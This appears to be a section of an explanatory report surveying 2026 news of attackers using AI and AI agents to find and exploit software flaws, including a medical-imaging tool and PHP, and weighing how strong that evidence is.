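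### Attacks with AI in 2026

Criminals had begun using AI on previously unknown flaws before this wider release. In May, O'Brien (2026) reported that Google had disrupted a group's attempt to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system-administration tool. The group planned to use it against many targets, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and the tool's developer has issued a patch. Although the exploit worked, it may have done little damage.

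This is consistent with what Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found for the first half of the year. Most of the AI-enabled activity it could observe helped attackers with their existing methods and was not fully autonomous.

By November there was stronger evidence of autonomy. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly adopting systems of several AI agents. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that analyses fixes and builds attacks from them. Slow patching leaves systems open to such attacks. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a separate case in which suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents that found a new flaw in MONAI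 Label, a medical-imaging program, and gained complete control of a university server. No fixed version of the program was available when the story appeared.

The university case is better evidence of danger than any benchmark score, because it was a real attack rather than a test. It also shows that AI can help attackers by finding flaws, even if most attackers already have plenty to use. But a news story doesn't show how many attempts failed, or whether the hackers would have got into that server, or an equally useful one, without AI. The list of known cases is also likely to be incomplete, because victims may never discover the most successful attacks or may not realise that AI played a part.

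Flaws found by AI can become dangerous even when the finder means well. In October, researchers raced to patch a major flaw that AI had discovered in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Before they finished, details leaked online and attempted attacks surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*).
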